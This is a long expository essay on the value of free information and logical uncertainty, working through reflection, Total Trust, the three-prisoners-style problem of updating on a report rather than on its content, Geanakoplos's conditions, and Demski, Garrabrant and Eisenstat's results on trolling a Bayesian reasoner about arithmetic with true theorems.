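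A graph that both Ramsey and Skyrms drew helps to locate the failure. Let V(x) be the expected utility of the best act for someone with credence x in A. For the even-odds bet, V(x) is the distance between 2x and 1, so the graph is V-shaped, with its lowest point at x = 1/2. For any decision that depends on A, the graph is made up of straight lines and never bends downwards, so the average height of any two points on it is at least its height midway between them. More generally, the average of V over the possible later credences is at least V of the average later credence, which by the martingale property is V of the present credence. The faulty procedure satisfies this inequality, since V is 0 now and 0.80 afterwards. But 0.80 is what the later reasoner will expect to gain, and the inequality gives the present reasoner a meaningful guarantee only if the present reasoner agrees with that later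 assessment.

### Reflection

Reflection is the condition that supplies this agreement. A reasoner satisfies it for A if

c(A given that my later credence in A will be x) = x

for every value x that has positive probability. Michael Goldstein (1983) and Bas van Fraassen (1984) introduced principles of this form, and Skyrms calls his version condition M. The faulty procedure breaks the condition as badly as possible, because the reasoner's credence in A, given that their later credence in A will be 0.9, is 0.

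A decision may depend on more than one statement, so the general proof needs reflection to hold for all the later credences together. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the sets of credences the reasoner might have later, and let Pᵢ be the statement that the reasoner's later credences will be pᵢ. Let EUᵢ(a) be the expected utility of act a under pᵢ. As before, a* is the best act now, and bᵢ is the act that a reasoner with credences pᵢ will choose.

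1. EU(a*) = Σᵢ c(Pᵢ) EU(a* given Pᵢ), because the reasoner will end up with exactly one of these sets of credences.
2. EU(a* given Pᵢ) = EUᵢ(a*), by reflection.
3. EUᵢ(a*) ≤ EUᵢ(bᵢ), because the later reasoner maximises expected utility.
4. EUᵢ(bᵢ) = EU(bᵢ given Pᵢ), by reflection again.
5. Therefore EU(a*) ≤ Σᵢ c(Pᵢ) EU(bᵢ given Pᵢ), which is the present expected utility of waiting.

The proof uses a partition of the reasoner's possible later credences, whatever produced them, and doesn't rely on evidence or conditionalisation. Conditionalising on a partition of answers is one way to satisfy reflection, because if several answers would all lead to credence x in A, then the credence in A given that one of them is true is an average of x's, which is x.

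Skyrms applies the result to a person who receives no outside information and is just going to think about a subject. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic probability". The result therefore applies directly to computation, as long as the reasoner has present credences about their later credences, and these present credences satisfy reflection.

Skyrms also draws some limits from it. A person who is certain that deliberation will leave them with credence x must already have credence x, so deliberation can only teach something if its result is uncertain beforehand. A person also cannot satisfy reflection while choosing a way of deliberating designed to produce good news. Applying the theorem step by step does not justify deliberating for ever, because if more free information is always available and the decision can always wait, a person who keeps collecting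 information never acts. The person has to compare acting now with a whole plan of deliberation, including any chance that the plan never reaches a decision, as with a search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Skyrms suggests a time limit with a default choice.

### From the martingale property to reflection

The martingale property and reflection look quite different, one being about an average and the other about a conditional credence. They come together if we follow the reasoner's credences all the way to the truth. Let c₀, c₁, …, cₙ be the reasoner's successive credences in A, and add a final term T, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. A sequence is a martingale in the mathematician's full sense if, given all the terms so far, the expected next term equals the latest one. The expected value of T is just the credence in A, so for the last step this condition becomes

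c(A given c₁, …, cₙ) = cₙ.

This is reflection, with the earlier credences included in what the reasoner takes as given. Averaging over the possible earlier credences gives reflection for cₙ alone. With the faulty procedure, the sequence starts at 1/2 and moves to 0.9 or 0.1. That step is fair, but the next is not, because the sequence always falls from 0.9 to 0 and always rises from 0.1 to 1. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) connects reflection with martingales and uses "martingale property" as a name for reflection itself. Here the term keeps its weaker meaning, an equality of averages.

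Skyrms uses a standard martingale theorem to show that the credences converge with probability 1 over an endless sequence of learning experiences. If all this learning were free and took only a finite time, a decision based on the limiting credences would also have an expected utility at least as high as a decision made now.

There is another route to reflection, which needs no final term. Suppose the martingale property holds for every statement, including statements about the reasoner's own later credences, and suppose the later reasoner will be certain what those credences are. Huttegger applies the property to the statement "A and Pᵢ". Only a reasoner whose later credences are pᵢ will give this statement any credence, so

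c(A and Pᵢ) = c(Pᵢ) pᵢ(A).

Dividing both sides by c(Pᵢ) gives c(A given Pᵢ) = pᵢ(A), which is reflection. So if the victim of the faulty procedure will know their own later credence, the martingale property must fail for some statement other than A. It fails for "A is true and my later credence in A will be 0.9". The victim's present credence in this statement is 0, but their later credence in it will be 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is 0.45. Checking that a reasoner's credences in one mathematical statement average out correctly is therefore not enough to show that thinking about that statement is safe.

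### Whether learning has to satisfy reflection

Reflection is not a requirement on every change of credence. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will persuade him that the rocks are harmless. In Skyrms's version, his credence that the rocks are dangerous stays above 0.1 even conditional on his later credence in this being below 0.1. This is sensible, and he arranges beforehand to be unable to act on his later belief. Reflection can also fail when people expect to forget things. Defenders of reflection reply that these changes are not learning.

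One argument for requiring reflection of learning comes from bets placed at different times. Skyrms reports that, where a person has finitely many possible later credences and will know them when the time comes, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from the person exactly when reflection fails. The bookmaker needs to know no more than the person does at the time of each bet. This improves on the sure loss over a digit of pi, where the bookmaker had to know the digit. Huttegger takes such a loss to show that the person does not regard the coming change as rational, but not that they should bring their present credences into line with it. Ulysses, for example, would be foolish to start doubting now that the rocks are dangerous just because he expects to doubt it later.

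Huttegger also argues from accuracy. If the inaccuracy of a credence in A is the square of its distance from A's truth value, the faulty procedure has an inaccuracy of 0.81 in every case, while staying at 1/2 has an inaccuracy of 0.25. The reasoner could do even better by planning to adopt credence 0 wherever the procedure gives 0.9, and credence 1 wherever it gives 0.1. In general, if y is the present credence in A given that the later credence will be x, then replacing x with y never increases expected inaccuracy, and reduces it whenever y differs from x. A person who plans to be as accurate as possible, but can tell cases apart only by their later credences, will therefore satisfy reflection. Huttegger extends the result from squared distance to a large class of inaccuracy measures.

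A third argument reverses the direction of Good's theorem. In *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, Huttegger (2014) postulates that genuine learning cannot lead a person to make decisions that are foreseeably worse than those they could have made before, and derives reflection from this. To see why it follows, suppose a reasoner's credence in A, given that their later credence in A will be 0.9, is only 0.7. Suppose also that they are offered a ticket that costs 80 cents, pays $1 if A is true, and is refunded if their later credence is not 0.9. If their later credence is 0.9, they will buy the ticket and expect to gain 10 cents. The present reasoner expects that purchase to lose 10 cents, and would do better to refuse now. Whenever the two credences differ, a price between them creates the same conflict.

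So for a reasoner who will know their own later credences, free information has nonnegative expected value in every decision if and only if reflection holds. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) uses measure theory, the general mathematics of probability, to extend the arguments from betting and from the value of information beyond finite cases.

### Trust without reflection

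The ticket argument works only if the later reasoner knows whether their credence is 0.9. But people can be unsure what they believe, or what their evidence supports. Dorst and colleagues call credences "modest" if they leave room for doubt about what those credences are. Reflection cannot hold for modest credences, because the present credence in Pᵢ given Pᵢ is 1, while a modest pᵢ gives Pᵢ a credence below 1.

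Modest credences can still be worth having. In one example, a reasoner has credence 1/2 in A, and will have credence 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if it is false. The later credence is closer to the truth in both cases, so for any decision that depends on A, the later choice is at least as good as the present one. Yet Reflection fails, because A is certain given that the later credence will be 0.9. The martingale property also fails, because the expected later credence is 0.55. Without self-knowledge, then, the martingale property is not necessary for free information to be safe, and the earlier example of the faulty procedure showed that it is not sufficient.

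Dorst and colleagues look for the exact condition. An early candidate, which they call Simple Trust, replaces the equation in reflection with an inequality:

c(A given that my later credence in A will be at least t) ≥ t.

Applied to the negation of A, the condition also implies that the present credence in A, given that the later credence in A will be at most t, is at most t. The later reasoner may be underconfident, as in the example, but A must be likely given that the later credence in A is high. The faulty procedure fails this condition at t = 0.9.

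Simple Trust is too weak to protect a person in every decision, and so is a stronger version that covers conditional credences. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample with three states, in which the person can accept or decline a bet. The later credences depend on which state is actual, and even the stronger version of trust holds.

| State | Gain from the bet | Present credence | Later credence if state 1 is actual | Later credence if state 2 is actual | Later credence if state 3 is actual |
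|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −13 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Expected gain | | −0.26 | 6.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The later reasoner will accept the bet in every state. The present reasoner knows this and expects to lose by it.

Total Trust, the condition that works, applies the same inequality to estimates of quantities as well as to credences in statements. For any quantity X, such as the gain from a bet, the present estimate of X conditional on the later estimate being at least t must be at least t. In the table, the later estimate of the gain is certain to be at least 0.30, but the present estimate is −0.26, so Total Trust fails. Dorst and colleagues prove that waiting is at least as good as deciding now in every decision if and only if Total Trust holds.

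They also prove that Total Trust requires the present credences to be a weighted average of the possible later ones, which is the condition in Huttegger's theorem about conditionalising. The weights need not match the probabilities of the later credences. In the example with 0.9 and 0.2, the present credence of 1/2 is an average with weights 3/7 and 4/7, although each later credence has probability 1/2. In the counterexample, the present credences cannot be such an average, because all the possible later credences favour the bet, so any average of them would too, and the present credences do not.

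Total Trust holds exactly when the reasoner expects each later estimate to be at least as accurate as the present one, on a wide range of accuracy measures. Huttegger's argument leads to the stronger condition because it compares the later credences with the best that the reasoner could make of them, while Good's theorem only compares waiting with deciding now.

This difference matters even for someone who will know their own later credences, if the decision depends on a single question. Dorst and colleagues describe four equally likely states, with A true in the first two and false in the others. The later credence in A will be 1 in the first state, 0.6 in the second and third, and 0 in the fourth. Reflection fails because A is true only half the time when the later credence is 0.6. The martingale property also fails, because the expected later credence is 0.55 and the present credence is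 0.5. Yet for any decision that depends only on A, the person does at least as well by waiting. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if A is true costs 55 cents. The person would decline it now but will buy it later in the first three states, gaining 45 cents in each of the first two and losing 55 cents in the third. The average gain over the four states is 8.75 cents.

The prize in a bet on the millionth digit of pi also depends on a single question, namely what that digit is. So a computation may still be worth running even if the bettor's credences break the martingale property during it. It is not yet clear how far this extends to questions with more than two answers. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person who would always wait before making any decision that depends on a given question must totally trust their later credences about it, but they only conjecture the converse.

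## Learning a result and learning that a procedure returned it

Good's theorem requires the possible answers to form a partition. A program's possible outputs always form one, if printing nothing counts as an output, because exactly one of them will occur. But the mathematical statements that the outputs establish may overlap, since more than one can be true.

A reasoner can learn from a computation in two ways. Conditioning on the content means updating on the statement the computation established. Conditioning on the report means updating on the event that this procedure returned this output, which takes into account what the procedure would have returned if the facts had been different.

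### Three numbers, one of them prime

Suppose a reasoner knows that exactly one of three large numbers, L, M and N, is prime, and gives each a credence of 1/3. A free program tests M, then N, and prints the first composite (non-prime) number it finds. The reasoner knows how the program works, and has not ruled out any of these cases:

| Prime number | Output |
|---|---|
| L | "M is composite" |
| M | "N is composite" |
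| N | "M is composite" |

If the program prints "M is composite", a reasoner who conditions on the content rules out M and gives L and N a credence of 1/2 each. If it prints "N is composite", L and M get 1/2 each. In both cases the credence in L rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the reasoner can foresee this before running the program, so the martingale property fails.

Suppose the reasoner can buy a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if L is prime. Its expected value is now 1/3 − 0.40 = −1/15 of a dollar, or about −7 cents, so the reasoner declines it. After the run, a reasoner who conditions on the content of the output will buy the ticket whatever the program prints. Running the program therefore has an expected value of −1/15 of a dollar by the reasoner's present credences, even though the program is free to run and prints only truths.

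A reasoner who conditions on the report notices that the program prints "N is composite" only if M is prime. After that output, the reasoner's credence that L is prime falls to 0, and the reasoner declines the ticket. The program prints "M is composite" if either L or N is prime, so this output raises the credence that L is prime to 1/2, and buying the ticket then has an expected gain of 1/2 − 0.40 = 1/10. The reasoner's prior credence in getting this output is 2/3, so the computation is worth 2/3 × 1/10 = 1/15. The martingale property holds too, because 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

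### The same output from different programs

The example has the same structure as the three prisoners puzzle, which Grünwald and Halpern use in *Updating Probabilities* to study when a person may ignore how they got a piece of information. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Whichever name a hears, conditioning only on the fact that the named prisoner will die raises a's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. If the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can, he behaves like the program that tests M first. In that case, if a hears "c", a can conclude that b will survive.

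What the reasoner should conclude from "M is composite" depends on the program that printed it.

| Program | Credence in L after "M is composite" | Value of the program to someone offered the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Tests M, then N, and prints the first composite | 1/2 | 1/15 |
| Tests N, then M, and prints the first composite | 0 | 1/15 |
| Tests M and N in an order set by a hidden coin toss, and prints the first composite | 1/3 | 0 |
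| Tests only M, and prints whether it is prime or composite | 1/2 | 1/15 |

Grünwald and Halpern state the exact condition under which updating on an output's content alone is enough. The output must be equally probable in every case that its content leaves open, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". The original program violates this condition because "N is composite" leaves open whether L or M is prime, but the program always prints it if M is prime and never prints it if L is prime.

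If the possible contents never overlap, the condition holds however the procedure selects its outputs, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that it is guaranteed to hold only in this case. They also prove that it must fail for at least one output when there are only two possible outputs, both might occur, and the reasoner is unsure whether both contents are true. "M is composite" and "N is composite" are such a pair, because both are true if L is prime. So no program that always prints one of these two sentences would be safe for a reasoner who conditions on the content.

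A procedure is safe even with overlapping contents if it picks a question by a method that does not depend on the answers and then reports the answer, whatever it is. For example, a program could pick one of the three numbers at random and print whether it is prime. If it printed "M is composite", both ways of updating would raise the credence in L to 1/2. A reasoner who uses such procedures can remember only the result and forget how it came about.

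Conditioning on the report can be difficult because the reasoner may not know how the source chose it. The prisoners story, for example, does not specify how the jailer chooses when he could name either b or c. Grünwald and Halpern note that people often realise which alternative messages mattered only after receiving one. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for cases in which a person does not know how the source selected the message. A reasoner who runs a program can at least read its code, but working out from the code what it would print in each case may take as much computing as running it.

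### Whether to conditionalise on what one learned

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that conditionalising on what one learns maximises expected accuracy. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that their proof covers only people who satisfy two conditions. The propositions they might learn must form a partition, and they must be certain that whatever they learn will be true. Someone who might learn P, and might instead learn "P and Q", breaks the first condition. Schoenfield proves that, in general, someone who learns P maximises expected accuracy by conditionalising on the proposition that they learned P. For a computed result, this amounts to conditionalising on the proposition that the procedure returned it.

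On the squared-distance measure of inaccuracy, a reasoner who conditions on the content has credence 1/2 in "L is prime" in every case, so their inaccuracy is always 1/4. A reasoner who ignores the program and stays at 1/3 has a lower expected inaccuracy, 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/9. A reasoner who conditions on the report has the lowest of the three, 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, objects to this kind of argument. The argument treats conditionalisation as a plan, and judges a plan by how well it does in the cases where the person carries it out, which are cases where the person learns E and not just cases where E is true. But in those cases the person also adopts the planned credence, and Horowitz argues that taking this into account leads to absurd results. Suppose a friend has decided to buy either a red or a spotted salamander, and will choose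 whichever one you believe they have bought. A plan to be certain that it is red will make you perfectly accurate, while a plan to stay at 1/2 will not, even though staying at 1/2 seems rational. Horowitz concludes that conditionalisation is a bad plan but a good disposition.

This problem does not arise for the reasoner with the ticket, because nobody's credence affects which number is prime. A defender of ordinary conditionalisation can also count the report as part of the evidence, and then both sides recommend the same credences. Whatever the right view of plans, the value of information is by definition a forecast of how well a person will decide after learning, and an accurate forecast must be based on which outputs will occur in which cases.

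### A search that finds nothing

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 that a large number is prime. A free search spends a fixed time looking for a factor, and finds one 60% of the time when the number is composite. The reasoner therefore has credence 0.5 that the number is prime, 0.3 that it is composite and the search will find a factor, and 0.2 that it is composite and the search will find none.

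If the search ends without finding a factor, a reasoner who conditions on that report raises their credence that the number is prime to 0.5/0.7 = 5/7, or about 0.71. A reasoner who treats the failed search as uninformative, which is an easy mistake to make, stays at 0.5 if the search finds no factor and drops to 0 if it finds one. Their expected later credence is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35, which is below their present credence of 0.5, so the martingale property fails.

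Yet this reasoner does not expect the search to make any decision worse. If it finds no factor, they will act as they would have without it. If it finds one, they will choose the best act for a composite number. For example, suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the number is prime. Without the search, the expected gain from buying it is 10 cents. With the search, the reasoner won't buy the ticket if a factor appears, so the expected gain rises to $0.50 − 0.7 × $0.40 = $0.22.

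A reasoner who ignores silence misses some profitable bets. If the ticket costs $0.60, this reasoner will never buy it, but one who conditions on the report will buy it after silence and can expect to gain $0.50 − 0.7 × $0.60 = $0.08.

Reflection also fails, because the present credence that the number is prime, given that the later credence will be 1/2, is 5/7. This does not conflict with the result that reflection is necessary for a reasoner who knows their own later credences. A reasoner who fails to notice the silence still gives credence 0.3 to the search's having found a factor, and so is unsure of their own credence. Suppose instead that they notice the silence but do not see what it implies, and that they are offered the 60-cent ticket with a refund if the search finds a factor. They would buy it now, expecting to gain 8 cents. After silence, they will know that there is no refund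 and will refuse to pay 60 cents for something they value at 50. Waiting therefore costs them an expected 8 cents. For decisions that depend only on whether the number is prime, ignoring silence is harmless in both cases.

### Geanakoplos's conditions

In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021), published almost unchanged from a 1989 discussion paper, the economist John Geanakoplos works out when information that is not a partition can do harm. One of the errors he sets out to model is about proofs. Someone who finds a proof of a statement knows that it is true, but failing to find one isn't enough to know that it is false.

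For each state s, let P(s) be the set of states that the person considers possible when s is actual. The person takes this set at face value, conditionalises on it, and chooses the best act. Three conditions matter:

- **Nondelusion.** The person never rules out the actual state.
- **Knowing that you know.** If the person considers state t possible when s is actual, then P(t) lies inside P(s). In other words, they would know at least as much in t as they do in s.
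- **Nestedness.** Any two of the sets either have no states in common, or one contains the other.

Geanakoplos proves that if all three conditions hold, the person does at least as well in every decision as they would with a less informative partition, including one that gives no information. If any condition fails, the person does worse for some credences and payoffs.

To see why the conditions are sufficient, compare the person with someone who has to act now. In states where the person learns nothing, both act in the same way, so the person loses nothing. Among the other states, let G be the largest set that the person might learn. When the actual state is in G, the person never considers a state outside G possible, because they know what they know. If they learn something when the actual state is outside G, they never consider a state in G possible, because the sets are nested. We can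 therefore consider G and the remaining states separately. Someone who learned only that the actual state was in G would do at least as well there as someone who didn't know this. The same reasoning then applies to the smaller sets inside G and to the states outside it, until there are none left.

In the example with three numbers, label each state by the number that is prime. The contents give P(L) = {L, N}, P(M) = {L, M} and P(N) = {L, N}. The reasoner is never deluded, but nestedness fails because {L, N} and {L, M} overlap without either containing the other. The reasoner can also know something without knowing that they know it. If M is prime, they know that N is composite but consider L possible, and if L were prime, they would not know that N is composite.

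The silent search has three states: "prime", "found" and "missed". If the reasoner ignores silence, P(found) = {found}, and in the other two states the reasoner considers all three states possible. These sets satisfy every condition, which is why the search does no harm.

But this requires the reasoner to update on the fact that the search found a factor. Suppose they instead update only on the content, "the number is composite", so that P(found) = {found, missed}. They are offered a ticket that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the number is composite and the search missed its factors. Before the search, their credence that the ticket will pay is 0.2, so they decline. If the search finds a factor, conditioning on the content raises that credence to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and they buy. They buy only when the search has found a factor, so the ticket always loses. Since the search finds a factor with probability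 0.3, its expected value is −0.3 × 30 = −9 cents. The reasoner violates the condition that if you know something, you know that you know it, because in "missed" they would not know that the number was composite. People are unlikely to make this mistake about a search they have just watched, but they could make it about a result they find in their notes.

Ignoring searches that find nothing becomes dangerous when there is more than one search. Suppose exactly one of the numbers L, M and N is prime, and a reasoner's credences that it is L, M or N are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 respectively. One of Geanakoplos's examples, which has three states with these credences, fits this case. One program looks for a factor of L and another looks for a factor of N, and each finds a factor if there is one. The reasoner updates on any factor found, but doesn't update when a program finds none.

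- If L is prime, only N's factor appears, and the reasoner is left with L and M.
- If M is prime, both factors appear, and the reasoner is left with M.
- If N is prime, only L's factor appears, and the reasoner is left with M and N.

The reasoner's credence in M starts at 3/7 and ends at 3/5 or 1. Before the searches, they would refuse a bet that wins $1 if M is prime and loses $1 otherwise, since its expected value is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7 of a dollar. After the searches, they will accept the bet whichever credence they end with, so the searches are worth −1/7 of a dollar.

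| Example | Nondelusion | Knowing that you know | Nestedness | Can a decision get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, conditioning on the content | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One search, ignoring silence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One search, conditioning on "composite" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two searches, ignoring silence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The two searches matter for any reasoner who learns by deduction. Geanakoplos reports Hyun Song Shin's suggestion that knowledge deduced from axioms must satisfy only nondelusion and knowing that you know. On that view, nestedness can fail. Geanakoplos shows that nestedness holds for a person who always works through the same list of questions in the same order and remembers every answer, yes or no, up to where they stopped. The reasoner in the example instead remembers only that L is composite in one case and only that N is composite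 in another.

A person who knew about their own errors could always repair them. After learning the set P(s), they would work out which states would have led them to learn exactly that set, and update on those states. These sets of states form a partition, and updating on one of them is the same as conditioning on the report.

### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

The harm in these examples is limited because there are only a few things to learn. Arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, and someone who chooses which of them to show a reasoner can do far more harm. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant proved this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Their "troll" shows the reasoner only true theorems, but picks them to push the reasoner's credences in a chosen direction.

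The simplest version, mainly due to Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner with credences c in the sentences of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which the proof takes to be consistent. It makes three assumptions:

- A program can calculate each credence.
- The credences obey the probability axioms as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- No theorem has credence 0.

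If a sentence has a credence strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can push that credence as close to 0 or 1 as they like.

A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem. The proof relies on the fact that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, whatever it answers for other sentences. Suppose there were such a program, S. Then we could write a program D that runs S on the sentence "D prints 0" and prints 1 if S answers "yes" and 0 if S answers "no". (There are standard ways to make a program refer to itself.) If a program stops, Peano arithmetic can prove what it prints. So if S answers "yes", D prints 1, and the sentence is refutable. If S answers "no", D prints 0, and the sentence is a theorem. S is wrong in both cases. Logicians express this by calling the theorems and the refutable sentences "recursively inseparable".

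It follows that there is a theorem t with c(t given x) ≤ 1/2. Suppose instead that every theorem had a credence above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2 given x. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by calculating each credence given x and checking whether it was above 1/2, which is impossible. (This treats the credences as exact fractions. If a program can only approximate them, the bound is slightly above 1/2, and the rest of the argument still works.)

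The troll now shows the reasoner the sentence "x implies t". This is a theorem, because t is. Its effect on the odds of x, the ratio of c(x) to c(not-x), follows in three steps:

1. "x, and x implies t" is equivalent to "x and t", so it has credence c(x and t).
2. "Not-x, and x implies t" is equivalent to "not-x", because a false statement implies everything. So it has credence c(not-x).
3. After conditionalising, the odds of x are c(x and t) / c(not-x), which equals c(t given x) × c(x) / c(not-x). This is at most half the old odds.

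The reasoner has learned that x implies something they doubt, so they become more doubtful of x. Demski compares this with learning that the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into pieces that reassemble into two balls, each the same size as the original. Many people trust the axiom less when they learn this.

The updated credences satisfy the same three assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the process. If the credence in x starts at 1/2 and each theorem exactly halves the odds, the odds go from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the credence goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. The troll can raise the credence in x by doing the same with not-x. If x is neither provable nor refutable, the troll can keep its credence oscillating for ever by alternating between x and not-x.

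The sentence x may itself be a theorem the reasoner has not yet seen. A ticket that pays $1 if x is true was worth 50 cents to the reasoner at the start, but they would sell it for 12 cents once their credence in x is 1/9. By their initial credences, watching the troll's three theorems and then selling has an expected loss of 38 cents.

The troll can prove "x implies t" by proving t, but the trick depends on not showing the reasoner t itself. Since t implies "x implies t", learning both has the same effect as learning t alone, and leaves the reasoner with credence c(x given t) in x. If the reasoner regarded x and t as unrelated, this equals their original credence in x, and the damage disappears. A reasoner who conditions on the content of "x implies t" does not consider why they were shown that sentence instead of the stronger t.

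In earlier work, Demski had the reasoner update on "t is provable" instead of on t, to try to make it respond to a new proof in a way its past self would endorse. "t is provable" is still a statement of arithmetic, although it sounds more like a report than t does. It does not specify which procedure found the proof or what else that procedure might have returned. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that a similar trick works against this reasoner for a wide range of sentences. The reasoner is certain that nothing false is provable, so when the troll lowers the reasoner's credence that x is irrefutable, the reasoner's credence in x must fall too.

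Demski worried less about outside enemies than about reasoners misleading themselves. A reasoner with unlimited computation still has to search for proofs in some order, and an unlucky order has the same effect as a troll. The theorem does not apply to every reasoner discussed below. The philosopher Haim Gaifman's update rule works on finite sets of sentences, and logical inductors, which base their credences on a kind of betting market, do not update by conditioning on theorems.

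### Predicting the troll

An obvious reply is that the reasoner should model how the troll selects proofs. Demski, who heard this reply in a discussion, compares the situation to drawing colored balls from a pit. Someone who sees a series of blue balls should conclude that blue is common if the balls are drawn at random, but not if the person drawing them is looking for blue ones. Similarly, a reasoner who expects to see only theorems that count against x should hardly lower its confidence in x when it sees them.

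In May 2016, Demski showed in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that building good predictions into the reasoner's credences, which is one way to act on this advice, doesn't work. The idea is that a reasoner who can guess the troll's next theorem will already be nearly certain of it, so seeing it will hardly change anything. Demski's argument is easiest to follow for a reasoner who updates on the theorems themselves.

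Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be a list of all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, which a simple program can produce. The troll goes through the list and shows the reasoner "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂", and so on. After n of these, the odds of x are the original odds multiplied by

c(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ given x).

This multiplier can only fall as n grows. Suppose its limit is a positive number r. At some point the multiplier is less than 2r. Given x and the theorems used up to that point, the credence that any number of further theorems are all true is more than r/2r = 1/2. So, given the same information, every theorem has a credence above 1/2, and every refutable sentence has one below 1/2. A program could again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. The multiplier therefore goes to 0, and so does the credence in x.

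This troll doesn't need to know anything about the reasoner, because a single list defeats every reasoner who satisfies the assumptions, even one with far more computing power than the troll and an excellent record of spotting patterns. The form of the next sentence is easy to predict ("x implies" followed by the next theorem on the list), but this doesn't protect the reasoner, who conditions only on the sentence itself. To be safe, the reasoner would have to foresee the truth of nearly all the theorems.

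### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat avoided this problem by changing what the reasoner conditions on. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (January 2018) describes a prior, or set of starting credences, over both which sentences are true and the order in which the reasoner will hear about them.

The construction starts from a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability. It generates a possible history by drawing sentences from μ one at a time, without end. If a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), the procedure rejects it and draws again. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere in such a history. Because each step requires only a check in propositional logic, a program can calculate these credences to any desired accuracy.

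When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence s, they condition on the event that s is the next sentence in the history, which is a report of s, rather than on s itself. Exactly one sentence comes next, so the possible events form a partition.

A troll has only limited power over this reasoner. If the announcements so far have not settled a sentence x, the next draw is x with probability at least μ(x), because rejecting other sentences can only make x more likely. So the credence in x is at least μ(x). By the same reasoning, the credence in not-x is at least μ(not-x), so the credence in x is at most 1 − μ(not-x). If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.01, no sequence of theorems can push the credence in x outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99 without settling x.

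The troll can still show the reasoner "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on. Each gives x another way to turn out false, because the history might later include "not-t₁" or "not-t₂". But these negations can rule out x only if they come up before x does, and x's chance of coming up next never falls below a fixed minimum. If the reasoner had the same credences about which sentences are true but conditioned only on the contents of the sentences it was shown, Garrabrant's argument would apply, and the troll could move those credences without limit.

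The credences also converge. A large finite set of sentences contains nearly everything likely to come up before x or not-x. After a finite time, the reasoner has seen every logical relation among those sentences that they will ever see. A later theorem that connects x with a sentence outside the set hardly changes the credence in x, because the draws will almost certainly settle x first. The final credences depend on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If these include all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the final credences respect all of its consequences.

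However, the limits on steering are weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the guaranteed range extends below 0.01, above 0.99, or both. Arithmetic contains many infinite families of similar sentences, such as "n is not a counterexample" for each number n, and nearly all the members of such a family must have almost no protection from steering.

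The prior also contains a false model of where theorems come from. However many one-sided theorems a troll has shown the reasoner, they expect the next sentence to be an ordinary draw from μ. They condition on the report, but with fixed and mistaken credences about what the procedure would otherwise have returned. Good's theorem therefore guarantees that they will not expect free theorems to hurt them, but someone who knows about the troll may rightly expect that the theorems will. The reasoner is also certain that, for every sentence x, either x or not-x will eventually appear. No search for proofs in Peano arithmetic can achieve this, because some sentences are neither provable nor refutable there.

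*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, adds a pool of randomly chosen programs to the prior so that the reasoner can learn patterns. Each program accepts or rejects possible histories within a time limit. The prior discards programs that reject what has already happened, and the others influence which sentences come next in proportion to their weight. A reasoner could thus learn to trust a machine whose outputs keep turning out to be true. But a program may eventually reject both a sentence and its negation, and the prior then has to discard the program. The reasoner may then be nearly certain that a pattern will one day fail even though it has always held, and even if it is a law of logic. The method also needs a near-guarantee that each sentence or its negation will appear within a known time, which makes it hard for the reasoner to predict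 that neither will appear for a very long time.

The same post points out that Eisenstat's original prior requires too much propositional logic. A reasoner who respects all of it can never be unsure whether a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is a tautology, although people can be. This reasoner would therefore learn nothing from running a computation presented to them as a propositional formula.

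## Personal possibility: Hacking and Pettigrew

Ian Hacking's reply to Savage, *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), lets people be unsure of any logical truth they have not yet worked out, including the long propositional formulas that are certain under Eisenstat's prior. He keeps most of the usual rules for credences but changes what counts as a possibility.

### What a person has not ruled out

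In Hacking's theory, credences attach to sentences, so logically equivalent sentences can have different credences. Something is personally possible for a person if they do not know it is false. For Savage's bettor, it is personally possible that the millionth digit of pi is 3 until the program prints 5.

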